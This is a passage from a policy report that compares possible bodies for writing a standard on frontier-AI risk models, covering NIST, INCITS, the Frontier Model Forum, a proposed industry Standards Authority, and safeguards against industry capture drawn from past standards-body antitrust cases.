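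The ballot reverses this, because INCITS must answer objections in writing but only members can vote. Suppose a consumer group persuades NIST to include a clause requiring modellers to recalculate the result assuming the steps are dependent. When the draft reaches INCITS, a developer's employee proposes changing "shall" to "should". If the group isn't a member, it can object during public review but can't vote on the change. A sponsor who uses this route should therefore pay for several independent groups to stay on for the ballot.

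Industry's influence at INCITS also goes beyond the vote. A trade association provides the staff, the starting material comes from the developers' own documents, and one of the two people who have spoken publicly for the project heads a developer-funded group. The panel in Denver was more mixed, with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. None of this proves that developers control the draft. Interested parties can check, because ANSI's rules let them request each voter's affiliation and interest category. They should do so before the first vote, and also ask INCITS to confirm that the project counts as safety-related, so that the one-third limit applies. That ought to be easy, because ANSI's announcement mentions risks to public safety.

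### Changes of administration

Most standards bodies don't depend on who is president, but NIST does. The new administration removed "safety" from the evaluators' name in 2025, and NIST later did the same with its consortium, as MeriTalk reported. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. The White House could give similar instructions about a zero draft on catastrophic risk. A future president might also want the draft to be much stricter, and companies would then hesitate to build their records around a text that could change every four years.

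The framework's history is somewhat reassuring, because NIST wrote it under President Biden and still promotes it under President Trump. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a set of slides from the Denver summit, features the framework prominently and quotes praise from companies such as IBM and Microsoft. But Congress had asked for the framework and industry liked it, and a demanding standard for risk models might have neither protection.

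A draft is most vulnerable to political interference while NIST is writing it. Once INCITS has opened a project, an administration could pull its staff from the committee but couldn't withdraw the text. Works by federal employees have no copyright in the United States, so ASME or IEEE could take up a published NIST draft if INCITS weakened it or lost interest. A sponsor should therefore press for early publication, even if the first version is rough.

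### Hazard levels set by the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would skip the committee and have NIST and other agencies publish hazard levels within six months. It names no sponsor and isn't written as a bill. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to models and facilities.

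| | Government hazard scale | Consensus standard for risk models |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles | How dangerous a model is, and which safeguards it needs | Whether the evidence for that judgement is sound |
| Who decides | Federal agencies | A balanced committee |
| Time to a first version | Six months, as proposed | Usually three years or more |
| Classified evidence | Agencies can use it | Mostly out of reach |
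| Who can change it | The agencies, including under a new president | The committee, after another ballot |

The proposal borrows from two existing scales. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention matches laboratory precautions to the microbes and the work involved. Nobody can measure an AI model's danger as directly as an inspector can measure a stock of plutonium, so officials would have to infer the model's level from tests or a risk model.

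Suppose the third hazard level began at $100 million in expected damage a year. The ransomware model's estimate of $54 million would put the system below that level, but a second modeller who chose the higher probabilities would get $111 million and put the same system above it. The company would prefer the first modeller. The agencies could avoid this problem by basing the levels on test scores alone, but they would then have to revise the levels whenever a test became too easy.

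The government should choose the safeguards and decide how much risk is acceptable, but six months is very little time. NIST took 16 months to produce a first draft on documentation, a much less contentious subject, and a rushed scale would probably rely heavily on the thresholds companies already use. A published draft on technical adequacy would also help the agencies, since examiners could use it to challenge a company's claim that its model belonged on a lower level.

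### How a US text looks from abroad

NIST describes itself as a "neutral convener", but its stated aims make that hard for other governments to accept. Schlenoff's slides list "Positioning the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena" as one of the laboratory's four areas of work. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March add the goal of countering adversaries' growing influence. This language may be meant for Washington, but officials in Beijing and Brussels can also read it. China is unlikely to adopt a NIST-convened text, and in Europe it would have the same limited status as an ASME or IEEE text.

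INCITS could avoid some of these problems because its AI committee also prepares the US position in SC 42. The people who write an American standard could propose the finished text there through ANSI on the fast track. ANSI's project notices must state whether the developer intends to submit a standard to ISO or IEC, so a sponsor can ask for that commitment at the start. Other countries would be more willing to vote for the text if its definitions didn't depend on American law and if foreign experts had commented on the zero draft, which NIST's process already allows.

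## Assessing industry bodies

A trade association runs INCITS, but INCITS still has to answer outsiders' objections. A body funded and governed by AI developers would have no such duty, so it would probably be the quickest of the candidates and the hardest to trust. One such body, the Frontier Model Forum, has published documents on AI safety since 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to launch another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Either could publish something on risk models while auditors under the White House accord are still settling their methods, but neither currently has the procedures to write a consensus standard.

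### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), by the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in June 2026. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House accord, were not among them. The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and similar business groups, but it has a policy against lobbying.

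The Frontier Model Forum has three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing safety research, and helping companies share information with one another and with outsiders. According to its *Membership* page, the Forum admits only firms that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. This excludes universities, consumer groups and independent risk modellers. Members must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, have a safety review that can delay a release, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

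Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each member has one board seat, and at least four of the six people in those seats work in policy or external affairs. The Forum also manages a separate research fund, which philanthropists helped pay for. One of the fund's grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well an AI system can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. A risk modeller could use the results as evidence when estimating one step of a biological attack.

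The Forum publishes little about how its members agree on a text, so if one company had a sentence removed from a draft, outsiders would have no way to know. For its work on biology, it convened company and outside experts in regular working groups, which "helped inform" three short papers. Its description of its governance mentions no ballot, no written answers to objections and no appeals. Readers can email comments on its technical reports after publication.

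However, the Forum's process is much faster than that of any other body assessed here. It published four technical reports in 15 weeks between April and August 2025 and a fifth, on cyber risks, in February 2026.

### What its report on risk thresholds offers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is the most relevant of these documents. This 13-page survey of how the Forum's members decide which extreme risks to manage and when to act on them would give a standards committee a starting list of harms. All six members' safety frameworks cover at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. A developer would therefore find it awkward to argue that these areas are too speculative to model.

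The report also describes a form of threat modelling that suits general-purpose systems. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to what AI might contribute, or start from something a model can do and work forward to possible harms. The Forum recommends combining the two. The resulting scenario specifies who the attackers are, which tasks they need help with and what other tools they would use. This method fits frontier AI better than JTC 21's, which starts from a product's intended purpose.

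Members generally use two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks the point at which a model could help cause extreme harm if its developer released it without extra safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer uses a deployment threshold to decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. A sound risk model matters most in this decision, because a test score alone can't show how much risk remains.

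The report gives much less guidance on estimating that risk. The Forum calls risk quantification in AI "nascent" and says that most estimates are qualitative and that numerical ones often come from consulting experts. The report gives no rules for choosing those experts, combining their answers or handling dependence between steps. The Forum's members also differ in how they assess likelihood.

They also lack a common numerical definition of severity. The Forum gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an example of the economic damage that frameworks are meant to prevent, while California's law counts damage above $1 billion from certain incidents as catastrophic. A developer that used the Forum's figure as its cut-off could leave out a $5 billion cyberattack that California would want it to assess.

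The largest gap concerns the baseline, the level of risk against which a company measures how much risk its own model adds. The Forum described its members' approaches in June 2025, and some may have changed since.

| Company | What it compares its model with |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, for the assessment before safeguards |
| Meta | Outcomes already possible with existing tools, including other frontier models |
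| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | Can adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without comparable protection |
| Google | Can adjust security if its model is no more capable than widely available ones that have caused no severe harm |

The choice of baseline can decide whether a company has to act at all. In the ransomware example, expected damage without AI was $12 million a year. Suppose a company adds safeguards only if its model raises expected damage by more than 25%, and each new model on the market raises it by 10% over the level reached with the previous ones. The third release exceeds the limit if the baseline is the original $12 million. If the baseline is the existing market, no release reaches the limit, even though expected damage grows to about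 $31 million after ten releases. The Forum calls this gradual growth "risk creep" and says that a shared approach would help, but it doesn't choose one.

It also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that this requires public debate as well as developers' judgement. A committee writing a standard on technical adequacy shouldn't set one either, but it has to specify the baseline, because estimates measured against different baselines aren't comparable.

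### Why these reports aren't consensus standards

The Forum's six members may agree on its reports, but the Forum lacks the other attributes that OMB's circular requires of a consensus body, such as balance and appeals. Developers hold every board seat, whereas ANSI usually limits any one interest group to one-third of the seats for safety-related standards. The Forum doesn't claim to be a consensus body. It says in its introduction to the report series that the reports should inform people about current practice and support efforts to develop standards. Its comments to NIST and Meserole's public support for INCITS project 594202x fit that role.

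A developer in California could still cite a Forum report in its next framework, since SB 53 allows for industry best practices. But the Forum mostly describes a range of practices without requiring any of them, so promising to follow such a report would commit the developer to very little.

ISAE 3000 requires the criteria for an audit to be neutral, but the companies being audited would have written the criteria in an industry body's standard. An auditor could accept them after checking for bias, but would need to explain why a document that lets each company choose its own baseline is neutral.

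### From a federal plan to a private one

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a much more powerful body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would fund it and the United States would lead it. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required to release a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

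Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had discussed his proposed AI standards body with the White House, European officials and rival companies, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year (SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026)). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

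Hassabis modelled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the new body, as it oversees FINRA (Bloomberg, as cited in Fortune, 2026).

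The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed new AI regulation. According to a Chinese-language account of reporting by the news site The Information, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

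On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times reported (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or in early 2027.

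The reported plan for the Standards Authority includes support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, and qualifications for independent auditors. The authority would also turn companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the government's evaluation centre at NIST. Risk models aren't among the reported functions, although the work of making vague commitments specific could easily include them.

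Much of this remains unconfirmed. Hassabis published his proposal under his own name, and OpenAI confirmed the joint work. But the authority's name, timetable, functions and independence from government come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. They also named possible leaders, some of whom had not yet been approached.

No launch, charter, chief executive or list of members had become public by early December 2026. The White House accord, which Trump and the companies signed five days after The Information's report, may have changed the plan. It commits the signatories to meet regularly to set standards, and they include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the federal plan. The three companies could use the authority for this work or let the accord's meetings replace it. A sponsor should find out which before spending time on either.

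### FINRA without the SEC

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work for them and monitors trading (Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026)). Its members fund it, but public governors must outnumber industry governors on its board. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, so a firm that dislikes a rule can't simply leave.

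The SEC supervises FINRA under federal law. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. It can also change FINRA's rules, inspect its work and overturn its penalties.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly member firms | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Would include independent experts and open-source developers | Not announced |
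| Government oversight | SEC | Federal | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary, then compulsory for US release | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Loss of access to the US market, once compulsory | Not announced |

The Standards Authority would therefore be a private body like FINRA, but without a supervisor like the SEC, which can reject FINRA's rules. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to act on evidence that Nasdaq dealers were coordinating their prices. It found that dealers had too much influence over the association, which then had to give the public a larger role in its governance. As with ASME's weak second draft, officials outside the body could insist on a fix.

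Congress would probably have to pass a new law to put the SEC in charge of AI, because the agency's powers concern securities. Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them, but other agencies have similar arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for instance, oversees the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes technical standards for the power grid.

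NERC is arguably a closer precedent for a risk-model standard than FINRA. Utilities founded its predecessor in 1968, after a large blackout, and compliance with its rules was voluntary for decades. After a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people, US and Canadian investigators found that violations of those rules had contributed to it. Congress then allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to make the standards binding. The industry's engineers still do much of the drafting, but the commission decides whether the standards are good enough.

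### The case for letting developers write it

Developers have evidence that other committees would struggle to get. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They could pool test results under a similar agreement, which would help decide how a risk model should handle dependence between the steps of an attack.

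Money is another advantage of industry bodies. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire world-class specialists and pay for large amounts of computing. If developers wrote the text themselves, they could also adopt it within weeks, while a regulator might take years to endorse a consensus standard.

People who fear federal licensing have a further reason to support this route. A voluntary body can correct a bad rule without waiting for Congress, and a company with a better method can decline to follow the rule. But this holds only if the body stays voluntary and open to competitors. If insurers, large customers or the government began to require its approval, the founding companies would in effect control a licence that their rivals needed.

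Two days before OpenAI's confirmation, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint has some basis. The working group would help decide which models count as frontier models, and it had not settled who could join. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, could become subject to standards they had no part in writing.

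Industry bodies' advantages are also stronger for testing than for writing a standard. Testing a frontier model requires access to it, expensive computing and scarce staff, whereas drafting a clause on expert judgement mostly requires people who understand risk models. Developers could supply evidence for the clause without controlling its wording.

### Five unresolved questions and who should pay

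Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the FINRA model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days after Hassabis's essay. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They think a FINRA-style body under the SEC could work, but list five problems that its design would have to solve:

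- independence, because the companies would pay for their own oversight;
- national security, because the body would hold secrets that foreign spies want;
- legitimacy, because allies may not accept an American industry-funded body, and the public has concerns beyond those of companies and security agencies;
- access and talent, because developers currently decide what outsiders can test, and most experts work in the private sector;
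- measurement, because nobody has a settled science of assessing frontier models.

Most of these problems would be worse for a private authority than for a government one. It would have no legal right to see a model that its developer wanted to withhold, and foreign governments would have even less reason to accept its decisions. Measurement would be equally hard for both.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend separating three functions that FINRA-style plans tend to combine: writing safety specifications, building testing tools, and carrying out evaluations. Only funders outside the industry should pay for the specifications. Industry could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. A standard for AI risk models would count as a specification, so on this view a Forum or Standards Authority paid for by developers shouldn't write it.

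The Forum's total operating revenue in 2025 was $3 million, which was enough to produce a steady stream of documents. A foundation or a government could fund a small drafting team at that scale, even if it couldn't afford the computing for large-scale tests. Independently funded drafters would depend just as much on developers for evidence, but they could refuse a developer's wording without losing their salaries.

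### The lesson of the financial crisis

Credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, are the closest warning from finance. Companies selling mortgage-backed investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Many investments with the highest ratings collapsed in the 2008 crisis.

The rating agencies' risk models underestimated how likely mortgages in different places were to fail together, which made pools of risky loans look much safer than they were. When house prices fell across the United States, many of the loans defaulted at once. AI risk models share this weakness when they treat the steps of a cyberattack as independent. The agencies had an incentive not to look for the error, because a stricter model would have produced lower ratings and annoyed the clients who paid for them. Developers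 who wrote their own clause on dependence would have the same incentive.

This history is weaker evidence against self-regulation as a whole. The agencies competed for business, whereas a single standards body has no rivals to take its clients, and banks under direct government supervision also failed in 2008. The crisis does show that a wrong technical assumption can last for years when everyone paying for the model benefits from it. A public standard at least lets outsiders see the assumption and challenge it.

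### Constitutional and antitrust limits

US courts limit how much government power a private body can hold. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that an unreviewed expulsion gave a private organisation too much power. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a private non-profit's role in running a telecommunications subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.

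A private authority that could by itself keep a model off the US market would therefore be open to challenge. An agency could avoid this problem by making the final decision itself. A risk-model standard raises fewer difficulties than a release ban, because an agency can review the finished text and endorse it with exceptions, as the NRC does.

A purely voluntary body avoids the constitutional problem because it uses no government power, but it may raise antitrust problems. Competitors who agree to delay their products could face a lawsuit even if they have good reasons. Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance even on what security information they can share.

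Consensus procedures offer some protection against antitrust claims. Under a 2004 law, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against any harm to competition, and a body that notifies the government faces lower damages if it loses. To qualify, the body must have the attributes listed in OMB's circular. The law protects the standards body but not the companies taking part. The Standards Authority would therefore have a legal reason, as well as a public one, to adopt these procedures.

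### How the two bodies do on the five tests

Industry bodies do best on speed. The Forum's record suggests that it could publish a report on risk estimates within months if its members wanted one. The Forum doesn't disclose when it starts a project, so outsiders can't measure the full time it takes, although they can for an ANSI standard. The Standards Authority would be slower at first because it still has to hire staff and agree on its membership.

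The members have more people who have tested frontier systems than any standards committee is likely to attract. The Forum's own description of the field suggests that they have shown less skill in estimating probabilities. The working group for the Standards Authority has considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers (李). Barnes founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Christiano advises the government's evaluation centre. Either would strengthen the authority's testing, but Christiano wouldn't count as independent of developers because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

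Openness to civil society is poor. Outside experts can join the Forum's working groups if invited, and anyone can send comments, but no public-interest group can vote. The Standards Authority could still do better, since it hasn't announced its rules. A sponsor with any influence over the three companies should use it now to ask for voting seats, because the founders will find it harder to give up control after the launch.

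An industry text would have international legitimacy only with users who accept almost any document. California and the accord's auditors could use it immediately. The European Commission could treat it as evidence of current practice, though a text by the companies it regulates would probably carry less weight than one from ASME or IEEE. Two days before the report on the Standards Authority, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan notes. A body of American companies with no government role would not meet that request. China would have even less reason to accept it.

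The Forum is fully exposed to capture because developers hold every board seat and pay the fees. This is by design, since the companies created the Forum to represent their shared work on safety. The Standards Authority's exposure depends on its board and funding, which are still unknown. A board with a public majority would be an improvement, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

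Both bodies could help a sponsor a lot without writing the standard. The sponsor would benefit most from asking the Forum for a technical report that pools members' test results on how dangerous capabilities rise together, with enough detail for outsiders to check the analysis. It could also ask each company to commit in advance to using the finished consensus standard, or to explain publicly which clauses it rejects. After the standard is published, assessors would need practical criteria for checking compliance. Appia might be suited to writing them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes it as an initiative that translates international standards into assessment criteria.

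## Checking for industry capture and limiting it

The Frontier Model Forum's members control it openly. In a consensus body, companies can gain the same control over a clause without breaking any written rule, so their control is harder to spot. Two US Supreme Court cases show how this happens, and their records are detailed enough to judge which safeguards would have helped.

### An official answer from the people who asked

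McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had long dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. In early 1971 a competitor, Hydrolevel, won over one of M&M's customers with a version that included a time delay. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the boiler code. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter to ASME, worded to get a negative answer, asking whether a device with a time delay met the code.

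Another M&M executive signed the letter, and ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin. He could reply without consulting the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as "unofficial". The staff sent out his text on ASME stationery without checking it, and M&M's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hardin's reasoning was also wrong because, as the appeals court pointed out, an installer could mount the device high enough to allow for the delay.

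Hydrolevel complained in 1972. The committee conceded that the code didn't ban time delays, but added a warning about them at the suggestion of James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared everyone. James's part in the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even if ASME had neither approved their actions nor gained from them. The majority reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. Justice Powell, dissenting, feared that societies would stop answering questions about their codes. ASME instead began publishing every technical question and answer, and it reviewed its answers and corrected a few. Other bodies tightened their rules too. The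 National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) now has the whole committee vote on formal interpretations, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor.

An AI developer could use the same method to weaken a clause. It might ask whether the clause on dependence applies to steps that "draw on different skills", and a chairman with ties to the industry could answer that it doesn't. Auditors would then have an official reason to accept a model that treats the steps as independent, although no committee had voted on the change.

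### A vote won with 230 recruits

NFPA publishes the National Electrical Code, which most states adopt with little or no change. In 1979 one of its expert panels approved plastic tubing for electrical wires as an alternative to steel. No single interest could hold more than one-third of the panel's seats, but the members who attended the annual meeting in May 1980 made the final decision. Anyone who had joined at least 30 days earlier could vote, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987).

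Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel tubing, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting with voters. They recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical papers, and none spoke at the meeting. The plastic tubing lost by 394 votes to 390. Its maker appealed, but NFPA's board rejected the appeal because the steel companies had not broken the rules, though they had circumvented them.

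The recruits cast 29% of the votes. Even a one-third limit on each interest at the meeting might not have stopped them.

A jury found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade and awarded the plastic tubing's maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was immune because it was trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. It held that a company with an economic interest is not immune when it helps decide a private standard, at least for the standard's own effects on the market. Following the association's rules did not make Allied's conduct lawful.

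The jury also found that Allied believed, at least in part, that plastic tubing was unsafe, and there was a scientific basis for worrying about toxic fumes. The 1984 code allowed the tubing only in buildings of fewer than three storeys. Allied may therefore have had a reasonable objection, but it won the vote without having to defend it.

Because of the vote, NFPA now requires 180 days of membership before a member can vote, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas…(well, not this time)*. NFPA (2024) told that year's meeting that later changes require advance notice of motions and that members' votes are now only recommendations to its Standards Council.

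These rules stop an industry from packing a meeting at the last minute, but it can still organise earlier. ASHE, a society for hospital engineers, has urged hospitals to sign up their staff before the membership deadline. NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026) gives voting recommendations on behalf of the sprinkler industry, which has more than 90 people on NFPA committees. This is open and legal, but a small number of voters can decide the result. At the June 2026 meeting, one motion on the code for fuel stations passed by 128 votes to 73 (NFPA, 2026), so 56 more opponents would have defeated it.

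Of the bodies that could write a standard for AI risk models, IEEE has the ballot groups that companies could pack most easily, because anyone who pays the fee can join one. Companies would find it harder to pack a committee with fixed seats, such as ASME's, but whoever appoints the members has more power.

Antitrust law is also unlikely to protect the public from a weak AI standard. To claim damages, a private plaintiff needs an injury to business or property. The companies that sued ASME and Allied had lost sales, but if developers together weakened the clause on dependence, the victims would mostly be people exposed to the extra risk. The committee's own rules would therefore have to prevent developers from weakening the standard.

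### Influence in ordinary committees

Research on telecoms suggests that companies benefit from helping to draft a standard, even when there is no scandal. In 2011 Rudi Bekkers and colleagues compared patents that companies had declared essential to a mobile phone standard with similar patents that they hadn't. A company's involvement in writing the standard predicted these declarations better than the patent's technical importance did. The evidence is indirect, since companies make the declarations themselves and may learn in meetings what to patent.

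Commercial interests can also slow a committee down. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied internet standards from 1993 to 2003. His 2012 paper linked their growing delays to conflicts that arose as the internet became commercial. A sponsor who gives developers many seats may therefore get a standard that is slower to finish as well as less independent.

For AI standards, the main evidence is the disputed head count of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 participants. Academics made up 16% of them and civil society 9%, according to questions the group sent to the European Commission (2025). Companies and consultancies made up 55%, about six people for each one from civil society, but the committee's own survey produced different figures.

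### Where a risk-model standard is exposed

| Point | What developers could gain | Visible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Leave out models that they use only internally | The scope is narrower than the law or audit it is meant to serve |
| Definitions | Compare each model with its rivals, so that none seems to add much risk | The wording comes from one company's framework |
| "Shall" or "should" | Make an expensive or embarrassing calculation optional | A requirement becomes advice between drafts, with no technical reason on record |
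| Editor | Choose the text that everyone else has to argue against | Most accepted changes come from the editor's employer or its allies |
| Interpretations | Narrow a clause without a vote | One person writes the answer, or the body hides who asked |
| Accreditation of reviewers | Have sympathetic people check the models | Only current or former developer staff qualify, or reviewers never find a serious fault |

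These signs are reasons to investigate, but each can have an innocent explanation. Suppose one draft uses "shall" 40 times and the next uses it 28 times. If the editor removed nine of those 12 because they repeated other clauses, the draft has lost only three real requirements. But if those three covered dependence between steps, it has lost one of its most important parts. A count wouldn't show this, so someone has to compare the drafts clause by clause.

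Accrediting reviewers deserves as much attention as the text of the standard, although it comes later. A strict standard achieves little if the reviewers who apply it need developers' approval to get work. Developers could also make the entry criteria too narrow, for example by requiring five years' experience at a frontier laboratory. That would exclude most independent modellers, even though it might sound like a demand for expertise.

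### Thirty seats and eighteen connected votes

A committee can satisfy the one-third balance rule and still depend heavily on developers' money. On a fictional committee with 30 seats, the rule means that no category may hold more than ten.

| Category | Seats | Members who depend on developers' money | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 6 | 6 | Salary |
| Cloud providers | 5 | 5 | Income from selling developers' models |
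| Consultants | 6 | 4 | A developer is a major client |
| Academics | 5 | 3 | Research grants |
| Companies that use AI | 4 | 0 | |
| Civil society | 2 | 0 | |
| Government | 2 | 0 | |
| Total | 30 | 18 | |

No category is close to the limit, but 18 of the 30 voting members may depend on developers' money. If everyone votes and a text needs two-thirds to pass, 11 members can block it. Voting together, the 18 could block any clause and would need only two more votes to pass one of their own.

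The developers, their consultants, the cloud providers and the academics won't necessarily vote together. A professor with tenure may ignore the wishes of a company that funds one project, and a cloud provider that could be liable for harm might want a strict standard. The developers and their consultants have ten votes on their own, one too few to block a text, but 13 if the three academics join them. Whether developers can block the standard therefore depends on relationships that the official categories don't show.

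A better rule would apply the one-third limit to everyone who has received more than a set share, say 10%, of their income or research funding from frontier developers over the past three years. In this committee, if all 18 exceeded that share, eight would have to give up their votes. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the sponsor should set it before anyone knows who the members will be.

### What the remedies cost and whether they work

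**Including regulator staff as members** has the best record, because the NRC helped rescue ASME's nuclear standard. It takes only a few experts' time, but it works only if the agency has such experts and lets them vote no. It is doubtful that the small US centre that tests frontier models meets both conditions.

Disclosing funding is the easiest remedy, since it mostly requires a form and a public list, but a standards body can't provide this information later if it didn't collect it.

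A list of employers wouldn't have been enough in the Hydrolevel case, however. It would have shown that Hardin worked for an insurance company, but not that the insurer's controlling owner, ITT, was about to buy M&M. Members should therefore disclose clients, grants and large shareholdings, and nobody who has discussed a question with the company asking it should write the answer.

**Public comment logs** record who proposed each change and how the committee responded. They would let outsiders check for several of the warning signs, and ASME's corrections suggest that publication makes people more careful. ASME's first nuclear draft received roughly 2,000 comments. Preparing that many for publication would take one person about two months, at ten minutes per comment.

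**Independent editors** cost more. At an assumed $200,000 a year, one would cost $600,000 over three years. The evidence for them is mixed. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying still concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". The groups' judgement isn't neutral, but developers can still put pressure on an editor they don't pay. Publishing the comment log would make that pressure easier to see.

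**Funded civil society seats** are probably the most expensive remedy. Six specialists working half-time, at an assumed $100,000 each per year, would cost $1.8 million over three years. The European Commission says that the groups it funds have become more active in technical committees, but that long procedures and the standards bodies' governance still hold them back. This is much better evidence that funding improves attendance than that it changes the text of standards. A sponsor should spend the money on people who can find a mistake in a risk model, even if they come from less well-known organisations.

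**Appeals** cost the standards body little, but they have a poor record of fixing a bad decision in time. The plastic tubing's maker lost its appeal within NFPA and waited eight years for the Supreme Court's ruling. Hydrolevel had sold its assets for salvage value before its case reached trial. EC&M reported another dispute over the electrical code, in which NFPA argued before ANSI that it had followed its approved procedures, and the appeal failed. Appeals would be more useful if the panel could annul a vote when a group had got around the rules, even without breaking them.

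A sponsor with little money should start with disclosure, the rule on interpretations and a public comment log. A sponsor with more money should probably pay for an independent editor before extra seats, because one editor affects every clause.

### Whether outsiders would write an ignorant standard

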